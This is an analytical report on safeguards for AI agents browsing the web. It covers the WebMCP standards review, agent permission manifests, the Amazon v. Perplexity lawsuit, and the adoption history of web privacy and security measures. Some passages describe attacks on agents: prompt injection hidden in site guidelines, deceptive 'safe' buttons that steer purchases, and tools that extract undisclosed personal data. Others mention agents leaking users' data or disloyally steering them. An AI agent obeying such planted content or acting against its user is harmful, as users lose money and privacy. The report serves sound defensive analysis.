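Cáceres had opened the TAG's review on 11 June, the day of WebKit's objection and two weeks before the community group was ready to request one. He told colleagues that WebMCP might have the most significant impact on web architecture he had seen. He had also taken part in WebKit's discussion of the proposal, so his objections in the TAG were not entirely independent of WebKit's. Christian Liebel, another reviewer, liked WebMCP. Ehsan Toreini expected people to exploit it but preferred to steer the proposal rather than block it.

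At the meeting on 5 August, Farolino argued that reviewers were blaming WebMCP for the risks of agents in general. An agent can already type a user's social security number into a pizza shop's ordinary web form. No interface inside a page can stop an agent from reading the user's email and entering personal details on the wrong site, so the protection has to come from elsewhere, such as the agent or the browser around it. If the W3C tied these problems to WebMCP and the proposal then failed, the problems would all remain.

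Matthew Atkinson of the TAG accepted much of this but argued that adding WebMCP to the web platform before its security problems were resolved would leave the web worse off. People can already use agents on the web at their own risk, he said, but WebMCP would make agents part of the platform. Sarah Drasner of Google replied that waiting wasn't feasible because agents were already in use, and that reviewers should compare what happens with and without WebMCP. Lola Odelola, who chaired the meeting, answered that the W3C shouldn't standardise an industry practice just because it exists.

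Farolino's argument works well for some dangers. If an agent copies a private email into the shop's gift message, it matters little whether the agent uses a form or a tool. A check on where the text came from, like the one Wang and colleagues added to BrowserOS, could in principle cover both.

WebMCP also creates new risks. A dishonest shop could design a `checkout` tool that takes a date of birth, even though the visible form has no field for one. An agent might supply it, and nothing on the page would alert the user. The editors could address this in the specification, for instance by requiring the browser to show users what a tool is about to receive.

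Some risks depend on how a site uses its tools. InfoQ (2026) warns that an agent can expose a permission gap that human judgement used to cover. A shop employee may be able to open a refund page but know not to refund orders above a certain amount. If the shop never built that limit into its software, an agent may not follow it.

There was also no agreed set of safeguards at the agent layer. In its trial notice, Google said what agents should do, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner had found that agents differed widely in what they could read and type. In September, Odelola told the TAG that Nick Doty, a leader of the W3C's privacy work, had opened an issue about security and privacy risks for which the WebMCP group had provided no mitigations.

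### The TAG's interim comment

Mozilla's support could have changed the balance between browser makers. In June one of its reviewers proposed that it stay neutral until there was evidence of how sites used WebMCP. By August, according to Farolino, Mozilla agreed that agents needed something beyond better HTML and supported the JavaScript version, with some requests. On 9 October Farolino told the TAG that the editors were changing the interface to gain Mozilla's support. He asked the TAG to delay its verdict until Mozilla had updated its position and the W3C had held its annual meetings, which took place in Dublin from 26 to 30 October.

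Some TAG members saw no reason to wait, since feedback is most useful while a design can still change. They were also struggling to agree on a label. When they had used their existing option, "satisfied with concerns", other groups had noticed the "satisfied" and ignored the "concerns".

On 26 October Liebel posted an interim comment for the W3C TAG and stressed that it was not a resolution. It acknowledges that agents can be slow and brittle on today's pages and that WebMCP addresses this. It then lists concerns that "ought to be addressed before WebMCP ships":

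- Websites might offer functions that only agents can reach, and in time stop working for people who use them in the ordinary way.
- Authors might lose their incentive to write accessible HTML. Some members therefore wanted the editors to finish the HTML version before anyone shipped the JavaScript one.
- Tools depend on natural-language descriptions, so a small model on the user's own device might not understand the language a site uses.
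- The name suggests a closer relationship to MCP than exists. The TAG suggested something like "Tools".

The TAG had not agreed on how much each of these points mattered. It decided to cover the security, privacy and identity problems of agentic browsing in a separate document. In doing so, it partly accepted Farolino's argument that the problems are wider than WebMCP, but it added that they are relevant to WebMCP too.

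The TAG had posted nothing further in its public review by 24 November, almost four weeks after the Dublin meetings ended. It was also unsettled which W3C group would take on WebMCP. In June its developers were preparing to move it to the existing Web Machine Learning Working Group, but early feedback from Apple was to move it out of that group structure, according to W3C's minutes. In September a TAG member said that Philippe Le Hégaret of the W3C was trying to form a new working group on communication between pages and agentic browsers. In late November an unofficial guide, *WebMCP*, still described the proposal as a community group draft with trials in Chrome and Edge.

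At one release every two weeks, Chrome 157 would have been due in early November. If the guide was up to date, Google had missed its original estimate for shipping WebMCP, possibly because of the reviews, the negotiations with Mozilla or ordinary delays.

### Deployment during the review

Companies began using WebMCP before the TAG reached a verdict. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting it into live products by late August. In September, OpenAI and its partners, including Google, ran a competition to encourage developers to adopt it. WebMCP's origin trial did produce evidence, as such trials are supposed to do before a feature becomes permanent, but promoting a feature during its trial makes it harder to withdraw afterwards.

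The reviews changed some things. To prepare for them, the community group completed an explanation of the proposal, a section on security and privacy, and a questionnaire, which it approved on 11 June, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). These were only the materials for requesting reviews. The security review that Jones had found missing in February was still under way in August. W3C's minutes show that by then its security groups had held two sessions on WebMCP, Onofri had drafted a threat model, and the community group had agreed to also seek accessibility and language reviews. Mozilla's feedback led to changes in the interface itself.

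At the June meeting, the group also began redesigning how a tool asks the user for input. It agreed to start with a mode in which the user answers on the page, and postponed a mode that would send the user to a separate address to enter sensitive details such as passwords. This work came from developers who wanted human approval to work in agents outside the browser, not from the TAG.

The TAG asked for the HTML version to be finished first, but it published the request too late to affect what developers tried. By then, sites had been registering JavaScript tools for months, and Farolino had already cited those registrations as evidence that developers wanted JavaScript.

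## Who decides when the user, the website and the vendor disagree?

With WebMCP, a shop chooses which tools to offer an agent. But some shops want no agents at all, even if their customers want to use one and the agent's vendor wants it to work everywhere. A safeguard for such cases also determines whose wishes the agent follows. Requiring the agent to ask before it buys something leaves the decision to the user, while requiring it to obey the shop's restrictions lets the shop overrule the user.

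Amazon sued Perplexity after Perplexity's agent kept shopping in Amazon's store against its wishes. An American appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026, but it ruled only on whether Perplexity had probably broken anti-hacking laws.

### What a user agent owes its user

Under an old principle in web standards, users' interests come first, then those of website developers, then those of browser makers. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that works alongside the IETF, published a similar principle in August 2020 as RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*. These principles guide the people who write standards. For example, if a proposed feature would save developers some work but expose users' browsing history, the users' interest should come first.

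W3C's *User Agents* (2026), a note that the TAG published on 22 October, applies the users-first principle to user agents themselves, including AI systems that act on websites. They owe their users three duties:

- Protection means that visiting a page should be safe, and that sites should learn no more about users than they need and users want.
- Honesty means explaining to users what is happening. If the software acts in ways they can't easily see, it should show them which sources it relied on, what it did and how that turned out.
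- Loyalty means putting the user's interests above those of the software's maker and everyone else. The maker may take payment, but this doesn't change whom the software serves.

An agent would be disloyal if it steered the user to a more expensive T-shirt at a shop that pays the agent's maker a commission.

The note is not a standard, and neither the W3C nor its members have endorsed it, so a company that ignores it breaks no W3C requirement. The TAG intends other standards to turn the duties into specific rules.

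The agent owes all three duties to the user and none to the website. The duty of honesty, for example, doesn't require it to identify itself to a shop as an agent, which is what Amazon wanted from Perplexity.

A loyal agent may still accept a website's conditions if doing so benefits its user. The TAG's example is copy protection. Around 2012, browser makers and the W3C worried that copyright owners would let people play their media only outside the web. Browser makers eventually agreed to ship a copy-protection system called Encrypted Media Extensions. It stops users from copying the media they play, but without it they might not have been able to play that media in a browser at all. The TAG acknowledges that many people consider this bargain a mistake. By the same reasoning, agents could agree to respect a shop's limit of one T-shirt per customer in exchange for access to the shop.

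### robots.txt

Websites already have a way to ask automated visitors to stay out. Since 1994 they have been able to publish a file called robots.txt for crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and other services. The IETF published a specification for it in 2022. The T-shirt shop's file might contain this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
Disallow: /checkout/
```

The star stands for every crawler, and in the other lines the shop asks crawlers not to fetch pages under those two addresses. The shop can also write rules for a particular crawler, using the name the crawler gives, but all of these rules are advisory.

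Whether crawlers respect robots.txt depends largely on what their operators want from the site. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, report that the major search engines have consistently followed it, while programs that scrape as much data as possible often don't. They did not measure compliance themselves but relied on Cloudflare, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it runs a scheme for charging crawlers. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a search engine needs continued access to websites, while a scraper may need their pages only once. Compliance with Do Not Track, a signal browsers used to ask websites not to track people, likewise depended on the interests of the websites receiving it.

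Robots.txt is also too coarse for agents. The shop can use it to ask them to avoid the checkout, but can't use it to invite only orders that the user has approved.

### A manifest for agents

Marro and colleagues propose a more detailed file, agent-permissions.json, which a site would publish at a fixed address. A shortened version for the T-shirt shop might look like this:

```
{
  "metadata": { "schema_version": "1.0.0" },
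  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": ".no-agent",
      "allowed": false },
    { "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#place-order",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Write product reviews." }
  ],
  "api": [
    { "type": "mcp",
      "endpoint": "https://shop.example/mcp",
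      "description": "Search and ordering" }
  ]
}
```

The resource rules refer to parts of the page. Agents may not click anything the shop has labelled `no-agent`, and they may click "Place order" only with a person's approval. A site can also set rate limits, such as ten posts an hour. The last entry points agents to the shop's MCP server, which is usually more reliable than clicking through pages.

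An agent framework can enforce the resource rules by checking each click against the file before it reaches the page, and Marro and colleagues wrote a Python library for this. The ban on reviews is only an advisory guideline, because the model has to interpret it and might not follow it. A hostile site could also hide a prompt injection in such a guideline, so the researchers advise frameworks to treat the text as untrusted. But a model that has learned to ignore instructions in web content may also ignore an honest site's guidelines.

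Agents are most likely to follow a website's rules when both sides gain from it. A shop wants sales, and an agent that follows its rules is less likely to run into a block or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. A news site funded by advertising has less reason to welcome even a compliant agent, because the agent may read the article without anyone seeing the advertisements. Marro and colleagues suggest payment schemes for such sites.

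Defaults would matter here as well, because if the popular frameworks checked the manifest automatically, a developer would have to switch the check off to ignore it. Marro and colleagues "suspect" that many agents would comply if they could, but they have built prototypes and have not tested this on the open web.

The shop would also find it hard to tell which agents are complying. It can count how many orders an agent places in an hour, but a click on "Place order" looks the same whether or not a person approved it. The researchers want sites to block only the agents that break the rules, but a site can't do that unless it can recognise those agents.

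### Should the browser enforce a site's wishes?

At W3C's November 2025 session on agentic browsing, Victor Huang suggested treating the agent as separate from the browser, so that the browser could enforce policies on what the agent sees. Chrome already limits which sites its agent can use, but Huang's suggestion would let websites set restrictions too. These would apply to any agent in that browser, whether or not the agent's framework supported a manifest.

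One participant liked this idea as a developer but said a publisher that didn't want crawlers would mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. The browser would then enforce the publisher's business interests against its own user. The participant expected agents to ignore any attempt to hide ordinary content from them, but thought marking a field as sensitive was a different and more useful case.

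Hostile sites could abuse the labels too. Dan Veditz, who had defended CSP against Hickson's objections, pointed out that a browser can't distinguish a legitimate site's honest hints from a malicious site's false ones. Mark Nottingham replied that this isn't a problem if hints only steer agents away from things. He argued that attackers will find the sensitive parts of a site anyway, and that hints would help defenders, who have to protect all of those parts.

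Veditz answered that a shop could, for example, label the button with the real price "unsafe" and add a transparent "safe" button, with a higher price, that only agents would notice. He thought that a well-known company would suffer a public relations disaster if anyone found out, but that many small shops might try it. He also said that steering an agent away from information its user wants is like copy protection.

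His example shows that websites' hints differ from MCP's. An unknown MCP server's hints can safely add a prompt, but a website's hint that hides something from the agent can change what the agent buys, even though the hint only restricts it.

Some users may also need an agent that disregards the hints. Thomas Steiner mentioned accessibility agents, which might have to read fields marked as sensitive to complete a task. A browser that strictly enforced those labels could block the help a blind user had asked for with a medical form. The browser could let users override the labels, but then the site's restrictions would be advisory again.

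### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Browsers send websites a label called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

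Amazon then tried a technical barrier, but it alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising automated activity as human browsing and putting customers' data at risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity replied that login details stay on the user's own computer and that users have a right to choose, and it accused Amazon of caring more about showing people advertisements (Insurance Journal, 2025). Amazon also has a competing interest, because it offers its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and a tool called "Buy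 For Me".

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser, a temporary ban while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On this reading, the website's refusal outweighs the user's consent. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court paused the ban before it took effect.

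Outside groups took sides much as the W3C discussion would suggest. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon. Mozilla, which makes a browser, joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) in supporting Perplexity.

### The appeals court's ruling

On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, lifted the injunction. Its decision depended on how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes:

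1. The browser on the user's computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for using the page.
4. The assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers played an active role by directing the assistant inside password-protected parts of the store. The court answered that these servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. It reasoned that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person, under the CFAA. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. They concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law.

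The court's ruling covers only what "access" means under the anti-hacking laws, on the facts about Comet before it. It did not decide that a user's wishes always prevail. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's statement that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". An agent that runs its browser on the vendor's own computers would contact Amazon from there, so the same reasoning might not protect it. Wilson Sonsini advises vendors to avoid such direct connections. That may reduce their legal risk, but running an agent on the customer's laptop gives the website no more control over it.

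On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), leaving the August ruling in place.

### From hacking law to terms of service

In a footnote to the ruling, the court wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity misdescribed how Comet works, the August ruling may protect Perplexity less, because the ruling depends on that description.

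Amazon has begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and Meta has declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see people's passwords or payment methods. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which the company says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

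Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a popup saying that an unauthorised agent violates the conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". The wording puts the responsibility on the customer. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises the same problem in his comments on McCarthy's article. He notes that if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon might have legal claims against the user. People could then get into trouble for not checking the terms of every site their agent visited. Goldman also sees the case for the website, which had stated its wishes clearly and needs some power to keep out attackers. But he expects website operators to claim more of that power than they need.

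## How long does adoption take, and why do some safeguards never arrive?

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity went from complaint to appeals ruling in nine months. Web safeguards have usually moved much more slowly. Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages 17 years after the IETF published its description of HTTPS. Some safeguards that W3C or the IETF worked on for years never protected many people.

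### Five safeguards, stage by stage

The table shows when each safeguard reached each of the six stages, from building the safeguard to blocking the unsafe alternative. The specification row gives the date of the first shared draft, except for HTTPS, where it gives the date of the IETF's published description. An empty cell means the safeguard has not reached that stage.

| Stage | CSP | HTTPS | Geolocation permission | MCP authorization | WebMCP |
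|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One team builds it | By 2010 | About 1995 | 2008 | Taken from OAuth | 2026 |
| 2. Others copy it | 2011 | About 1995 | 2008 | Taken from OAuth | 2026 |
| 3. Shared specification | 2011 | 2000 | 2008 | 2025 | By 2026 (community group draft) |
| 4. Platforms ship it | 2013 | About 1995 | 2009 | By 2026 | |
| 5. On by default | | 2026 | 2009 | | |
| 6. Unsafe alternative blocked or marked | | 2017 | 2016 | | |
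| Years between stages, in date order | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 5, 17, 9 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 7 | 1 at most | Under 1 |
| Longest wait | For a default, 13 years so far | From specification to first labels, 17 years | From default to blocking, 7 years | For a default, 20 months so far | From test version to other companies' products, 6 months |

Some of these dates depend on which event is counted. Chrome's address bar began trying HTTPS first in 2021, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025), but the table uses 2026, when Chrome extended this to links and began requiring the user's permission before opening an unencrypted public site. Using 2021 would shorten HTTPS's last gap from nine years to four, but the 17-year wait would still be the longest. WebMCP also differs from the rest of the group because it is an interface with some safeguards attached, and browsers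 may never have a reason to block the alternative.

In the three older cases, writing the specification took less time than getting everyone to rely on the safeguard. The longest wait came after browsers or websites could already use it.

The geolocation prompt was on by default from the start because it arrived with the feature, when no site yet depended on getting a visitor's location without asking. Seven years later, when Chrome stopped sharing locations with unencrypted pages, some sites depended on the old behaviour. A safeguard is therefore much easier to add to a new feature than to an old one, which is a reason to settle the rules for agents' payments before many shops and products depend on there being none.

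### The S-shaped curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people remain to adopt them. The logistic curve describes this pattern:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*r*(*t* − *m*)</sup>)

Here *p* is the share that has adopted the technology at time *t*, *m* is the time when the share reaches half, and *r* sets the speed. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, when many people have adopted the technology and many others are left to copy them.

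The curve is easier to work with when adoption is expressed as odds, the share that has adopted divided by the share that hasn't. On a logistic curve, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount, *r*, every year.

Thompson and colleagues put the HTTPS share of Chrome's page loads at 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020. The midpoints of these ranges are 37.5% and 97%, which give:

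1. In 2015 the odds were 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6, and the log-odds were −0.51.
2. In 2020 the odds were 0.97 / 0.03 = 32.3, and the log-odds were 3.48.
3. The log-odds rose by 3.99 in five years, or about 0.8 a year.
4. Going from 10% to 90% means going from log-odds of −2.20 to 2.20, a rise of 4.39. At 0.8 a year, this takes about five and a half years.

The answer changes considerably within the published ranges:

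| HTTPS share in 2015 | HTTPS share in 2020 | Yearly rise in log-odds | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% | 1.09 | 4.0 |
| 45% | 99% | 0.96 | 4.6 |
| 37.5% | 97% | 0.80 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 95% | 0.76 | 5.8 |
| 45% | 95% | 0.63 | 7.0 |

The 2020 figure matters most because going from 97% to 99% triples the odds, from about 32:1 to 99:1. The fastest case combines the lowest starting figure with the highest final one, and since the ranges cover different operating systems, it may not describe any of them.

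A logistic curve can pass through any two such points, so this calculation can't show that HTTPS followed one. Figures from the years between give a rough check. If the two points are from mid-2015 and mid-2020, the curve gives 64% for November 2016, when Google's *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (2016) reported that more than half of pages loaded over HTTPS. The curve gives just over 80% for the end of 2017, but the EFF's figure was 66%. The EFF may have measured something different, though the gap suggests that HTTPS grew more slowly in the middle of the period and faster towards the end.

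The curve fits poorly for the years before growth took off. Extended back to 1995, it predicts that about one page load in 14 million used HTTPS, which is implausibly low for a technology that Netscape had introduced to protect payments. It also can't explain why growth started when it did, because the formula doesn't include free certificates, browser restrictions or public concern about surveillance.

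The curve also fits poorly at the late end. It predicts adoption above 99.9% by 2025, but Chrome on Windows was at 95%, or 98% excluding private sites. The remaining cases, such as home routers and neglected redirects, were not just late adopters on the same curve. Five and a half years is therefore a rough guide to how long a new agent safeguard's growth phase might last, if it has one.

### P3P: labels without checks

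CSP, HTTPS and geolocation prompts all reached the major browsers, so their dates cannot be used to estimate the risk of failure. Three other safeguards reached at least some browsers and were later dropped. They are not a random sample either, and many proposals must have ended before anyone built them, but their failures are instructive.

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) let a website describe its privacy practices in a form that browsers could read. For example, the T-shirt shop might publish a file saying that it used phone numbers only to complete orders. A customer who had set her browser to warn her about sites that would share her phone number with others would see no warning at this shop. W3C began the work in 1997 and made P3P a Recommendation in 2002.

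P3P required websites to write privacy policy files and browsers to read and act on them. *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2013) reports that Internet Explorer 6 to 9 and Netscape 7 supported P3P, but Firefox, Safari and Chrome never did. About 10% of 5,739 websites tested in 2003 used it. P3P was more common among online shops, and *P3P Deployment on Websites* found it on 21% of the sites in the top results of e-commerce searches.

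Internet Explorer gave websites a strong reason to adopt one part of P3P, a short code summarising how a site used cookies. By default, the browser rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, without this code. But it checked only whether the code contained certain unacceptable terms, so a meaningless code passed. Amazon sent the made-up term "AMZN", and Facebook at one point sent "HONK".

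For *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected these codes from 33,139 websites and found errors in 34% of them. Internet Explorer's default settings allowed the cookies for 98% of the invalid codes. Thousands of sites used identical faulty codes, which the researchers traced to blog posts and a page on Microsoft's support site. Of the 100 most visited sites, 48 had a code, and 21 of those codes contained errors. These error figures are minimums, because the automated checks could detect contradictions and missing terms but not well-formed codes that were false.

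P3P had no technical means of making sites follow their privacy policies, as its specification acknowledged. Regulators could have punished sites for false policies, but as of June 2012, Cranor, who helped write P3P, knew of no public enforcement action based on one. She considers the lack of incentives a bigger obstacle than the format. By the time P3P was finished, pressure from the US government had eased and industry had largely lost interest.

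The P3P working group stopped work in 2006 for lack of support from the companies that would have had to implement the next version. Microsoft later removed P3P from Internet Explorer 11 on Windows 10, and W3C retired the specification in 2018.

MCP's read-only hint creates a similar incentive when applications skip their approval prompts because of it.

### Do Not Track: every browser, few websites

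Do Not Track was much simpler. When a user turned it on, the browser added `DNT: 1` to its requests to signal that the user preferred not to be tracked. The website and the advertisers on its pages then had to decide how to respond.

Browser makers adopted Do Not Track quickly. It was proposed in 2009. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari added the signal in 2011, and Chrome followed in November 2012. Judged by browser adoption alone, Do Not Track would look more successful than almost anything in the table.

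Few websites acted on the Do Not Track signal. The specification explained how a website could report its response to the signal, but not what that response had to be. The W3C group struggled to agree on what counted as tracking. Advertisers would have lost data by complying, and no law required them to.

Browsers couldn't make the Do Not Track signal a general default either, because *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) required it to reflect a deliberate choice by the user. This rule gave the signal a clear meaning but limited its use to people who found the setting. W3C closed the working group in January 2019 because too few websites and browsers had deployed the full system or planned to.

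### Key pinning: a safeguard that could lock everyone out

HTTP Public Key Pinning dealt with a weakness in HTTPS. Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and any of them can normally issue a certificate for any site. An attacker who tricks or breaks into one authority can get a certificate for the T-shirt shop and impersonate it. With pinning, the shop sent browsers the fingerprints of its approved keys. The browsers stored these fingerprints for a set time, during which they refused to connect unless the shop's certificate chain included one of those keys.

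Unlike the websites that received Do Not Track, browsers had no reason to ignore pins, but a mistake in pinning could be disastrous for a site. If the shop pinned its keys for 60 days and then lost them, returning customers might be unable to open the site for up to 60 days, even after the shop got a valid new certificate. An attacker with a false certificate could also pin their own key and lock people out of a shop that had never used pinning.

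Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, proposed removing public key pinning from Chrome. He cited Helme's August 2016 count of only 375 sites using pinning among the top million, plus 76 testing it without enforcement. Safari and Edge didn't support it. Palmer knew of no confirmed attack that used hostile pins, but he considered the risk serious because it extended to sites that had never chosen to use pinning.

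One participant in the discussion argued for patience because such a change might need 10 or 15 years to catch on. HTTPS shows why low early adoption can be misleading. But the same participant admitted that hostile pinning was a fair objection, and more time would not have prevented it. Another participant thought site owners were right to worry more about losing their site altogether than about a rare interception.

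Google's *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72* gives low adoption and these two dangers as the reasons for dropping the feature. Palmer recommended relying on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets site owners discover false certificates. Certificate Transparency is much safer to deploy, but critics pointed out that it may reveal an attack only after it has happened and that small sites may have nobody watching the logs.

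Chrome still had built-in pins for a few organisations, including Google, Facebook and Dropbox, when its developers proposed the removal. Pinning could work for companies with skilled security teams and direct contact with the browser maker, but that did not justify offering it to every site.

### Global Privacy Control: the same idea with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC) resembles Do Not Track. The browser sends `Sec-GPC: 1`, which asks a site not to sell or share the user's personal information. Unlike a Do Not Track request, a GPC request has legal force in some places. California gave people a right to opt out in 2018, two years before GPC's designers brought their proposal to W3C.

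*Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) reports that California's requirement to honour the GPC signal took effect in January 2021 and Colorado's in July 2024. Published counts of the states with such a requirement range from eight to twelve, partly because some rules are unfinished. *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked* (The Record) reports that California fined the cosmetics company Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 and Disney $2.75 million in February 2026 for ignoring the signal.

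GPC has reached browsers more slowly than Do Not Track did. *Lepiej późno niż wcale?* (Marteklas, 2026) reported in late October that Edge had just begun to introduce a built-in setting. Apple added one to a test version of Safari, but *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control* (Heer, 2026) notes that it was switched off and placed in the "Advanced" tab. A California law probably prompted these changes, since it will require every browser to offer such a setting from 1 January 2027, as *California's Opt Me Out Act* (Mahoney, 2026) explains. Chrome's setting may appear only where it is legally required, according to *Chrome's GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required* (Cubbins, 2026).

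Websites have responded more to GPC than they did to Do Not Track. W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), written by GPC's designers, reports that over 385,000 sites declare that they comply. It also quotes Amazon, which received about 349.5 million requests to opt out of certain advertising in 2025, mostly from visits with GPC switched on. Amazon's figure is for requests rather than people, and a site can declare compliance with very little effort.

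Sites may not honour an opt-out signal even when they receive it. The privacy organisation webXray examined web traffic in California in March 2026 and found that 55% of the sites it checked set advertising cookies despite an opt-out, according to 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out*. webXray also reported that Google ignored the signal 86% of the time. Google, Microsoft and Meta disputed the findings, and a cookie alone doesn't prove that a company sold or shared someone's data.

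Some requests are lost when one company passes them to another. The browser's signal reaches the T-shirt shop, but if the shop's server then contacts an advertising company, the server has to pass the request on in another format. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) found that inconsistent implementations of the advertising industry's format lost users' choices in some cases, and that advertisers did not respect those choices in others.

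The law has therefore given websites a new reason to act, but it doesn't guarantee compliance. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the improvement as steady but slow. In October 2026, W3C's Technical Architecture Group was "satisfied, but with concerns". It worried that GPC's close fit with American laws might limit its use elsewhere.

### Will agents move faster?

Agent safeguards may well spread faster than HTTPS did, because a few companies supply most of the leading models and browsers and can update their products automatically. For example, OpenAI's retrained model for Atlas reached all its users without any work by site owners.

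Specifications are moving quickly too. MCP went through five versions in 20 months and added authorization four months after its release. WebMCP went from a public proposal to an approved browser trial in nine months. By comparison, Mozilla's engineers were discussing the idea behind CSP by 2007, but Firefox didn't ship it until 2011.

However, the threat to agents keeps changing, whereas the threat to HTTPS connections stayed much the same while adoption grew. Someone on a café's network wanted to read or change traffic in 1995 and still did in 2020. Gray Swan's prompt-injection attacker became far more successful against the same model after further training. So a company could install a defence everywhere and find a few months later that it no longer works well.

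The designs are also less settled. MCP, for instance, deprecated automatic registration 16 months after recommending it. Developers who adopted it promptly now have to change their software again, while those who waited can go straight to the newer method. Fast revisions can fix a bad design before it spreads, but they also give developers a reason to wait.

Some parts of the system also have many suppliers. Many agents run outside browsers, and many developers run the MCP servers that agents connect to. Much as with CSP, a few companies can provide the mechanism, but thousands of others have to use it properly.

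### Publishing a rule and protecting people

How quickly a specification is finished is a poor predictor of how soon it protects anyone. MCP has required PKCE, which protects login codes, since March 2025, but most of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested for their 2026 study didn't enforce it properly. Protection can also arrive long before the specification is finished, as it did with location prompts and CSP's `'strict-dynamic'` keyword.

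For agents' purchases, a useful measure would be the share of all orders, including those placed through MCP servers and terminals, that wait for the user's approval. Counting the companies that support the approval rule could overstate its success, as it would have for Do Not Track in 2012.

Safeguards that one company can enforce inside its own product will probably spread faster than HTTPS did. For example, Google can send Chrome users a fixed list of banking sites in an ordinary update. Safeguards that need work from thousands of server owners are more likely to take years, unless hosting companies do most of that work for them, as Smithery did with logins.

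## Which forms of governance speed agreement?

MCP's specification has moved much faster than the W3C's work on Do Not Track did, and decision rules probably explain part of the difference. At the W3C, a single participant can file a formal objection, which must then be resolved. A change to MCP needs approval from only five of its eight core maintainers, in a seven-day vote.

Research on older standards suggests that commercial rivalry slows agreement and that a neutral tie-breaker can speed it up. But a group can also agree quickly because everyone in it benefits from a weak rule.

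### Committees and markets

Suppose two companies make shopping agents, and each has designed a format for shops to mark actions that cost money. Shops would rather support one format than two, so both companies gain if they use the same one. But each prefers its own, because adopting the other's would mean rewriting its software. Say a shared format is worth 14 to the company whose format wins and 10 to the other, while two separate formats are worth 6 to each.

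The companies could leave the choice to the market. Each month, either can ship its own format and commit to it for good. If only one ships, the other follows, but if both ship in the same month, they are stuck with two formats. Alternatively, they could form a committee in which each company either insists or gives way every month, and neither ships until they agree. If both give way, they toss a coin.

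Assume that each month of waiting reduces all these values by 10%. Let *q* be the chance that a company ships in a given month, *p* the chance that it gives way, and *V* what it can expect at the start of the month. In equilibrium, both of a company's options are worth the same to it:

- Market: 6*q* + 14(1 − *q*) = 10*q* + 0.9*V*(1 − *q*)
- Committee: 12*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 14*p* + 0.9*V*(1 − *p*)

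The left side, which also equals *V*, is the value of shipping or giving way. The right side is the value of waiting or insisting. Solving these gives:

| | Market | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a company ships or gives way in a month | 58% | 23% |
| Average time until the contest ends | 1.2 months | 2.5 months |
| Chance of a single format | 59% | 100% |
| Expected value to each company | 9.3 | 10.5 |

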